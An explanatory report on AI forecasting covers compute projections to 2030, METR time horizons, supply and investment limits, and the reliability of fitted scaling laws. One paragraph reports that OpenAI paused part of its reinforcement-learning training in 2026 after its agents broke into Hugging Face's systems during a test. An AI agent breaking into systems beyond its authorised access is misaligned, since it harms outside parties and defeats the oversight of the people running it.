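# Extrapolating AI capability trends across several doublings of compute: what the forecasts assume and why critics call them speculative

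## What it means to extrapolate AI progress over several doublings

To extrapolate is to extend a pattern beyond the range of the data in which it was found. AI forecasters mostly extrapolate trends in computing power and measured ability, and they tend to extend them a long way. A typical example is *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study by the research organisation Epoch AI, commissioned by Google DeepMind. It projects that, on current trends, developers will train the largest models of 2030 with about 1,000 times the computing power used for the largest models of 2025. That is about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024) in five years, or one every six months.

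Epoch AI then predicts what AI systems will be able to do by 2030. For example, it expects them to write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language and to help mathematicians turn a sketch of a proof into a formal one. When Epoch AI made these predictions, nobody had trained a model anywhere near the projected size. It relied on regularities that researchers had observed in much smaller models and assumed they would continue to hold.

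### Compute, scores and the other quantities

Compute is the amount of calculation used to build or run an AI system. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, probably took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*. Grok-3, released by xAI in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP. The projection for 2030 is 10²⁹ FLOP, which would have taken the largest AI cluster of 2020 over 3,000 years at its peak speed of about 10¹⁸ operations a second.

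Forecasters prefer to express numbers this large in doublings or orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time, the time it takes to double, stays constant. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which means it has doubled every five to six months.

During training, developers adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, over trillions of pieces of data until its predictions improve. Running the finished model is called inference. A training run uses compute once, whereas inference uses more each time someone runs the model, and Epoch AI estimates that inference takes 60 to 80 percent of the compute at large developers. The two kinds of compute are partly interchangeable, since a model often gives a better answer when it uses more inference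 compute to work through a longer chain of reasoning. A forecaster who counts only training compute therefore misses one source of improvement.

Loss measures a language model's error in predicting text, and training consists of reducing it. A model that always gives the word that comes next a one-in-eight chance has a loss of three bits per word; at one in four, the loss is two bits. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to compute, the number of parameters or the amount of data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and its human authors checked, describes the usual form, in which each doubling of an input brings the same fractional improvement. Each further gain of the same proportion therefore takes twice as much compute as the one before, which is why forecasts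 are expressed in doublings.

Loss means little outside a laboratory, so people usually judge AI systems by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. On MMLU, a well-known test of broad knowledge, GPT-3 got about 44 percent of the questions right in 2020. By 2024 several models had passed 86 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent that human experts reach. Scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so a trend on such a test has to flatten even if ability keeps improving.

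Time horizon does not have that built-in ceiling. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50 percent horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR corrected an error in its calculations that March, so later tables differ somewhat. These figures measure how hard a task is, not how long a system can work alone. An AI system is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

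Forecasts also count algorithmic progress, which is any improvement that gives the same ability for less compute. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that this progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten every two years, or about three a year. Combined with fourfold yearly growth in physical compute, that gives about twelvefold yearly growth in what forecasters call effective compute. At these rates, "ten doublings" takes five years if it refers to physical compute and less than three if it refers to effective compute.

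### The chain behind a forecast

Any forecast that uses spending on AI to predict what AI will do in a given year relies on the same series of steps, whether or not the forecaster writes them down. Money buys chips, which supply compute. More compute lowers loss, lower loss raises test scores, and higher scores go with greater ability in real work. At some date, that ability reaches a level the forecaster cares about.

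Growth in compute depends on expected capabilities, because investors will pay for the next round of chips only if they expect the resulting models to do something customers want. Epoch AI therefore treats investment as a key uncertainty in its projection. Most of the other possible bottlenecks, such as power, data and chip production, are engineering and supply problems that an outsider can at least try to estimate.

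The link from compute to loss has the best evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that scaling laws have held with surprising consistency over several orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI sees little public evidence that they are breaking down. But Epoch AI adds that people often confuse this with a weaker claim about useful tasks, where scores could improve less than hoped even if the laws for predicting text stay valid. And if every model so far has scored no better than chance on a task, those scores can't be used to estimate how much more compute it will take before a model starts to improve.

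It is harder to extrapolate from test scores to real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, which most jobs lack. For its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. A trend that holds for checkable tasks may also hold for judgment, from a lower starting point, but results on checkable tasks alone cannot show whether it does.

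The forecast date depends heavily on how the forecaster defines the target. Many forecasts predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Epoch AI defines AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human, though definitions vary a good deal. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave median dates for two targets that sound alike: 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

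### Forecasts from inputs, from outputs and from a threshold

Forecasters enter this chain at different points, and what can go wrong depends on where they enter.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts progress from inputs, starting with compute. Its stated rule is to look at how an input has grown, investigate the causes, and assume that the growth will continue unless there is some obvious reason why it should not. This method is useful because much of it concerns physical things that people can check. If a projection implies a training run that draws gigawatts of power, for example, they can investigate whether the power stations will exist. Epoch AI's shorter companion piece, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, examines the main candidates for a slowdown in this way and finds none of them compelling before 2030. Epoch AI is more guarded about abilities. It predicts performance only on benchmarks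 where models already show progress, calls the result a minimal baseline, and says that the method cannot give a date for general intelligence.

Forecasters can use METR's time horizons to extrapolate from outputs, plotting measured ability against the calendar and extending the line without modeling compute. The trend already includes the combined effect of money, chips and better methods, so forecasters don't have to estimate each separately, but they also can't tell from the line whether one of those causes is about to change. The result also depends on which part of the past they extend. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes to a working month of 160 hours requires a thirtyfold increase, or just under five doublings. Those doublings would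 take a little over 14 months at the 89-day rate and almost 32 months at the 196-day rate.

A forecast can also start from a threshold, by estimating how much compute a target requires and then asking when developers will have it. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, extrapolated the steady improvement of computer chips, and predicted human-level AI for 2029. The most influential modern version, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020, gave a median date of around 2050, and later updates moved it earlier.

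In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) estimates the chance of human-level AI by 2030. He assumes that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A thirty-year-old has lived for roughly a billion seconds, so learning to that age takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs passed that figure around 2023 without producing human-level AI, and Erdil concludes that developers have enough compute for training but lack the right algorithm. Evolution found such an algorithm, and physical limits imply that it used no more than about 10⁴⁵ FLOP to do so. AI developers have so far used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP in total. With no information about where the required total lies between their figure and evolution's, Erdil gives each order of magnitude equal probability. If developers' total grows 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, it will cover three of the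 fifteen orders of magnitude between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, which gives a 20 percent chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to 10 percent to account for doubts about the model, then adds that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The arithmetic is simple, but the 20 percent comes from assuming an even spread, which is a way of expressing ignorance. Sarma and colleagues make a similar criticism of this whole family of forecasts. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to such inputs can move the predicted date by decades.

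Erdil accepts this because extending current trends can also miss important developments. He points to a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and could not do. The table omits programming, mathematics, image generation and reading comprehension, so extending its trends would not have predicted the systems of 2025. He argues that extrapolation works better for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and that reasoning from what a task requires works better for the rest. Epoch AI's restriction to benchmarks that already show progress reflects much the same view. But Epoch AI stops at those benchmarks, while Erdil goes on to consider the remaining tasks, where he thinks most of the economic value lies.

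### Who relies on extrapolation and who disputes it

Epoch AI and METR supply most of the trend data in this debate, and both extend their own trends to some degree. The AI Futures Project goes further in its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, which follows a path from the systems of that time to AI that automates its own research within a few years. Critics object to different steps in the forecasts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that current methods can reach general intelligence with any amount of compute. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on adoption, and expect firms and institutions to take a long time to make use of new capabilities. Other critics include statisticians who have reanalysed the raw data METR publishes. Ramez Naam, in his November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the step from test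 scores to real work. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he argues that the real research tasks their systems can handle are far shorter than extensions of METR's chart imply, and that at OpenAI the length of these tasks has also grown far more slowly than the extensions imply. He grants that the forecasters have in many cases been "stunningly accurate", and that they built their models before such data existed.

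Almost everyone in this dispute accepts some extrapolation, but they disagree about how far a trend can be extended beyond the data before the result deserves little confidence. The distances vary widely. Epoch AI's ten doublings of compute follow at least 28 recorded doublings, from fourteen years of growth at four- to fivefold a year. The five doublings needed to reach a month-long time horizon follow roughly twelve, and the measurements are less certain for the longest tasks. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Erdil's fifteen orders of magnitude amount to about fifty doublings, with no observations along the way.

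## Projecting how much computing power there will be

Epoch AI's projection of ten further doublings of training compute is easier to check than most long extrapolations, because somebody has to buy the chips, house them and supply the electricity. Epoch AI points out that anyone who extended the trend in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. Its report *AI in 2030* also works out what a developer would need to train a 10²⁹ FLOP model.

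### What a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would take

The compute in a training run is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run. Developers have increased it mainly by using more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Each year, hardware costs grew 1.9-fold and power needs doubled. Training compute has grown faster than supercomputer performance, partly because developers also run the machines for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models, the largest of their day, has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

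Funding is the most uncertain part of the projection. Epoch AI expects the cluster of chips behind a 10²⁹ FLOP model to cost about $200 billion, close to 1 percent of US GDP in 2025, though its shorter summary says "over $100B". The model itself would account for only billions of dollars of this, since a developer can use the same chips for other work. To show that investors might pay, Epoch AI extrapolates the revenues of the largest AI developers, which had been growing two- to threefold a year and at that pace would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. It also estimates that doubling output in half of all remote work tasks would raise GDP by 7 to 10 percent. The revenue projection also covers several doublings, and it can't count as independent support because revenue and investment will probably both disappoint if models stop improving.

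Epoch AI finds that the power needed for a frontier training run has grown 2.1-fold a year. The largest runs of 2025 drew over 100 megawatts, and if the trend continues, those of 2030 would draw about 10 gigawatts, more than all but the largest power plants generate. Epoch AI argues that developers can split a run across several sites and add power quickly with solar panels and batteries or with gas generators that bypass the grid. It concedes that anything beyond a few gigawatts might still be unmanageable by 2030.

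The 10-gigawatt figure also depends on how long the run lasts. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, 10 gigawatts spread over many linked data centres can power about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips, which together complete 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. With those chips, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would take 200 days at 10 gigawatts, or 60 days at about 33 gigawatts. Better chips will reduce both figures by 2030, but the projection is much easier to meet if runs become longer.

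Electricity use by AI as a whole is harder to estimate. Epoch AI puts it at 1.2 percent of world electricity demand in 2030 in one passage and 2.4 percent in another. The higher figure assumes that use starts at 10 terawatt-hours in 2023 and doubles every year to reach 640. But seven doublings from 2023 to 2030 would give 1,280 terawatt-hours, or almost 5 percent, because each additional year of growth doubles the result.

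Data is the last requirement. Training sets for language models have grown 2.7-fold a year, and the stock of public text written by people is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens (words or pieces of words). Epoch AI thinks developers could use up that stock before 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. It says images, video and audio might enlarge the stock tenfold or more, if training on them brings comparable gains. Models can also generate their own training data, especially in areas such as programming where a computer can check the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on problems from people that totaled only tens of millions of tokens, and the model generated trillions of tokens from them. Epoch AI acknowledges that it is uncertain how broadly this works in subjects where answers can't be checked this way.

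### How soon one run would need every chip

In *AI in 2030*, the compute used in training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, while the total capacity of leading AI chips in use grows only 2.3-fold. These rates cannot both last indefinitely, but Epoch AI notes in a footnote that a frontier run uses only about 2.5 percent of installed capacity, so runs can grow faster than the total for a time.

That room is a factor of 40, and its duration is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose runs grow by a factor *g* each year and stay the same length. After *t* years, one run occupies this share of the world's capacity:

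share = 0.025 × (*g* / 2.3)^*t*

The share of all chips that a single run needs reaches 100 percent after *t* = ln 40 / ln(*g* / 2.3) years, where *g* is the factor by which runs grow each year. That is 4.8 years if runs grow fivefold a year and 6.7 years if they grow fourfold, so a single run would need every chip sometime between 2030 and 2032.

The projection for 2030 implies a thousandfold increase in five years, which is almost exactly fourfold a year. At that rate, one run would occupy about 40 percent of all installed capacity by 2030. No developer has close to that share now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that it needed roughly half of that to serve its users. If one run can never take more than 10 percent of the world's chips, the compute used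 in a single run can grow faster than total capacity for only about two years.

Longer runs postpone the collision, because a run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips. Epoch AI mentions reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. Stretching them to nine months would cut the number of chips by a factor of 4.5 and delay the collision by two to three years. Developers can do this only once, because a separate Epoch AI analysis puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months. Beyond that, a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods to overtake the longer run. If training time kept growing 1.4-fold a year, it would reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

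Faster chip production would help much more. The 2.3-fold annual rate matches what Epoch AI found for Nvidia's chips since 2019. Epoch AI's later estimate, which covers all major chip designers since 2022, is 3.3-fold. At that rate, a single training run would not need all the world's computing power for another 9 to 19 years. But the period since 2022 includes the surge in orders after ChatGPT. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that manufacturers add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, the total will eventually grow at the same rate, and the limit will again be between five and eight years away. A projection to 2030 therefore passes this check only if one developer controls a very large share of the world's chips, runs get longer, or chip production speeds up again.

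### Why the growth might slow

An economic limit lies behind the shortage of chips. For years AI could grow much faster than the economy because it started so small. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. That is almost 1 percent of world output and takes most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. The leading developers can still grow faster than the industry by taking share from other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will hold about 80 percent within five years.

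After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that to sustain fourfold growth then, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even allowing for cheaper computing. If spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or 7 to 8 percent of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. It does not expect growth in compute to stop suddenly, because even flat spending would add more and better chips each year.

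Time is the other constraint. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Edelman and Ho (2025) argue that investors will not pay for a thousandfold increase in one go when the returns are so uncertain. They will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait to see what the resulting product earns, and then decide about the next. Each round takes longer, because larger orders run into slower kinds of construction:

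| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Pay for a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

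Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI has over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect the growing delays to push this to around 2035.

The size of this delay is less certain than its direction. Edelman and Ho estimate eight months per tenfold increase, but allow that it could be four. They also assume that investors wait for each product before funding the next. If benchmarks or early revenue persuade investors sooner, the funding rounds can overlap. Construction can also go faster. xAI built Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. And the delay applies first to a company's total stock of chips, so a developer could keep its training runs growing fivefold a year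 for another year or two by giving training a larger share of that stock.

*AI in 2030*, published by the same organisation in the same year, reaches a more confident conclusion. Epoch AI names three credible reasons why growth might depart from the trend: a change in how society directs AI development, through investors' mood or strict regulation; a shortage of chips or energy; and a change in how developers build AI, such as automating research, which could speed up growth. Its summary also answers more specific arguments for a slowdown. Spending might fall sharply, but Epoch AI saw little sign of this while revenues kept rising. Better algorithms might reduce the need for compute, but algorithms had been improving all along and developers had used more compute anyway. Companies might move chips from training to inference, but a better-trained model makes each hour of inference more valuable,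 so Epoch AI expects training and inference to grow together.

These replies make a sharp break before 2030 look less likely, but they don't show that fourfold growth can continue for the full five years, since several milder constraints could each slow it somewhat. *Slowdown After 2028*, an outside analysis, estimates a somewhat lower rate from hardware alone. It compares the roughly 24,000 chips behind GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 faster ones planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, and finds that the speed of a frontier training system grows about 3.55-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes five and a half years.

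### The projection against events to the end of 2026

Spending has kept up so far. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity in electrical power, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, its computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. Anthropic, which started from a smaller base, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. These figures don't look like the slowdown that Edelman and Ho expect, although they expect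 it mainly at larger scales than these companies have reached.

The biggest data centres have also grown on schedule. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, slightly faster than the 2.1-fold yearly growth behind the 10-gigawatt projection. Planned sites would continue this growth for a while. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month. If the largest training run grows four- to fivefold a year and reaches 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2030, the largest run at the end of 2027 should need 2 to 3 × 10²⁷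 FLOP, which that site could complete within three weeks.

The size of the largest site may grow unevenly in the meantime. Colossus 2, the successor to the Memphis site, was the largest in the world in November 2026. In posts on the page *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI forecasts that no much larger site will appear until the second half of 2027, and that growth will return to trend around the end of that year.

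Shortages have raised prices more visibly than they have stopped construction. In its earlier study, Epoch AI judged training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030 and expected power to run short first and chip manufacturing second. In 2026 some of the clearest pressure has been on chips. The hourly price of using an AI chip had risen about 30 percent by May as OpenAI and Anthropic competed for supply, according to Epoch AI's collection of posts, *Our latest work*. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, rose from 52 percent of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, according to the same collection. War added another risk. In an April 2026 analysis also listed there, Josh You judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the build-out but could slow data-centre construction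 and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

Epoch AI also sees some evidence that growth in total new chip capacity has slowed further since 2024. The change is not statistically significant, though, and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in the sales figures.

### What nobody outside the companies can measure

More chips in the world do not guarantee larger training runs, and the record of growth in training runs is much weaker. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. GPT-5 very likely used less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

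Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in method. Developers first train a language model to predict vast amounts of text (pre-training), then refine it on more specific tasks (post-training). Until 2024, most models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made post-training far more productive, so a developer could cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training achieved what had previously required $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more time, data and experiments than it could manage while rivals were catching up.

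Epoch AI regards this as temporary. Developers could multiply post-training compute with little effect on the total because it was such a small share. Once it makes up much of the total, multiplying it means multiplying the total too. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. However, the trend follows the models trained with the most compute, which aren't always the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. Someone who extended the trend to predict the best available model would have assumed far more compute than its developer used.

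It is hard to establish whether GPT-6 brought the return to trend. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, and reports plans to bring 400,000 online. These figures do not include the length of the run. If 100,000 Blackwell chips (the generation Nvidia named) each perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and spend 30 percent of their capacity on useful work, they complete about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A 200-day run, or one using lower-precision arithmetic that the chips perform twice as fast, would double the figure. OpenAI disclosed in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, but the location does not show how much compute the training used.

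The training compute of other recent models is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, from 2025, is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure it inferred largely from comparisons with other models and labels "Speculative". In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *My picture of the present in AI* informally estimates about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, based on a guess at how many chips the company could have spared for three months.

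When Epoch AI gave the growth of training compute as fivefold a year in November 2026, it had little evidence about the most recent closed models. Four- to fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would imply a run of 2 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, and the estimates for Mythos and Astra fall short of that. But at the same rate, reaching 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030 requires only 4 to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026, which Grok 4 had roughly reached a year and a half earlier. The projection for 2030 could therefore still come true even if growth has recently slowed.

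In 2026 OpenAI also chose to suspend part of its reinforcement-learning training, a form of post-training in which a model learns from scored attempts, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *GPT-6*, a commentator's page about the model, dates the pause from 14 to 28 August. Two weeks make little difference to a trend that doubles every five or six months. But none of the six arguments for a slowdown that Epoch AI answered in 2025 involved a company stopping for safety reasons when it had the chips and money to continue. Longer pauses of this kind would make a projection based on chips, power and investment too high, even if every supplier delivered on time.

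## From computing power to test scores

If developers obtain a thousand times more compute by 2030, how much their models improve will depend on how compute lowers loss and how lower loss raises test scores. Researchers have tested both links, but mostly over much smaller increases in compute.

### The formula for loss

Most forecasts of loss build on a formula from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

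loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, which is above zero because most sentences can continue in more than one way. The term *A* / *N*^α is the extra loss from a model's limited size, and *B* / *D*^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The constants *A* and *B* set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Hoffmann and colleagues published the values *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their losses use natural logarithms, so 1.69 corresponds to about 2.4 bits per token.

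Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which makes compute *C* ≈ 6*ND*. A developer with a fixed budget must therefore choose between a larger model and more data. At the best split, *N* grows in proportion to *C*^(β/(α+β)) and *D* in proportion to *C*^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these into the formula makes both error terms shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ *C*^(−αβ/(α+β)) = *C*^(−0.154)

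Reducible loss is all of the loss except *E*. Each doubling of compute cuts the reducible loss by about 10 percent (a factor of 2^(−0.154), or 0.90). After ten doublings, a little over a third of it remains.

Developers also use the exponents to decide how to divide compute between model size and data. Because α and β are close, the two should grow at about the same rate. A scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 had instead implied that developers with ten times more compute should make their model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more data. Companies went on to build models of up to 530 billion parameters and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trace the difference to the small models behind the 2020 law, many of them under 100 million parameters, and to a training schedule that did not vary with the amount of data. To test their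 advice, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests. The 2020 law had looked smooth over many orders of magnitude, but developers who followed it still used much of their compute inefficiently.

### How precisely the experiments fix the curve

The 2022 formula needed correcting too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The published confidence interval for the exponent that governs the split ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. An interval that narrow would have required about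 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. One of the original authors later confirmed that the errors arose because the team had averaged the fitting errors instead of summing them, which made their fitting program stop too early.

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the check with a more exact reading of the chart and finds an interval over forty times wider than the published one. Both checks are consistent with the advice to increase model size and data about equally.

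Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected values are *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these, each doubling of compute removes about 12 percent of the reducible loss, and ten doublings leave 29 percent. The correction matters more the further the formula is extrapolated. At 10²¹ FLOP, inside the range of the experiments, the original and corrected formulas give losses within half a percent of each other. At 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest runs of early 2025, the original gives 1.79 and the corrected one 1.88. That gap of 0.09 is larger than the reduction in loss that either formula predicts from a further thousandfold increase in compute, which is 0.07 for the original and 0.04 for the corrected one.

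### Tests beyond the fitted range

A formula with five adjustable numbers can easily fit old data, so it's more informative to fit it to small models, write down a prediction, and only then train the large ones. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) did this in particle physics in *Predict before you train*. Their models classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of a collision, by what produced them. They fitted Hoffmann's formula to 136 results from runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and then trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times as much compute. All five losses were within 0.66 percent of the prediction.

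This is a success, though the 1 percent figure makes it look somewhat better than it was. The measured loss fell by only 3.5 percent across the five models, from 0.786 to 0.758, so an error of 1 percent would have been more than a quarter of the change. It is fairer to compare the predicted fall of 0.024 with the actual fall of 0.028. Uslu and colleagues also could not determine the floor *E*, because any value from zero to about 0.2 fitted nearly as well. The floor made little difference over a factor of 113, but it determines where the curve levels off much further out. Their exponent for data was 0.06, against 0.28 in Hoffmann's formula, so a forecaster can use the same form of the law in another field but has to measure the rates again.

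The form itself is open to dispute. Hoffmann's formula adds the effects of model size and data as if they were independent. At Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing them together lowers loss more than this allows, and they raised the sum of the two error terms to a power *k*, which they also fitted:

loss = (*A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β)^*k* + *E*

With *k* = 1 this is Hoffmann's formula. On one set of training runs, Hoffmann's formula accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation among held-out runs inside its range, but its loss predictions for three models trained with about ten times more compute were off by 5.17 percent on average. The new formula's were off by 0.70 percent. On another set of runs, the two formulas' errors were close, at 2.46 and 2.31 percent. Videau and colleagues were testing their own proposal, and the mixed result leaves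 open which formula to prefer. But a 5 percent error at ten times the compute is larger than the entire percentage improvement that either version of Hoffmann's formula predicts from a thousandfold increase in compute beyond 10²⁶ FLOP.

The same problem appears in Hoffmann's own data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the full set of runs well, but that a version fitted only to the lower-compute runs predicts the higher-compute ones less accurately as the gap widens.

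One cause is that, to save money, many developers often train every model in their experiments at a single ratio of tokens to parameters. *D* is then just a multiple of *N*, and both error terms become powers of the same quantity. If α and β are nearly equal, the terms have nearly the same shape, and curve-fitting can barely tell them apart. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows mathematically that, to a first approximation, the smallest possible variance in the estimate of *A* grows with the inverse square of the difference between the exponents, so halving the difference quadruples the variance. In Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, the difference is only 0.018. A developer who keeps the same ratio can still extrapolate the sum of the two terms, but the extrapolation becomes unreliable if the ratio changes, as it would if training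 text ran short.

A fitted law also applies to a particular way of building models. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report designs that make the curve steeper, whereas researchers have mostly believed that a better design only lowers it. By adding layers partway through training, they matched the loss of a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, with 1.55 times less compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10²¹. A model trained with eight times the largest fitted compute fell on the predicted curve. They project an advantage of 2.7 times at 10²⁵ FLOP, over 8,000 times the compute of their largest run. If such gains hold up, forecasts that extend an older design's curve are too low.

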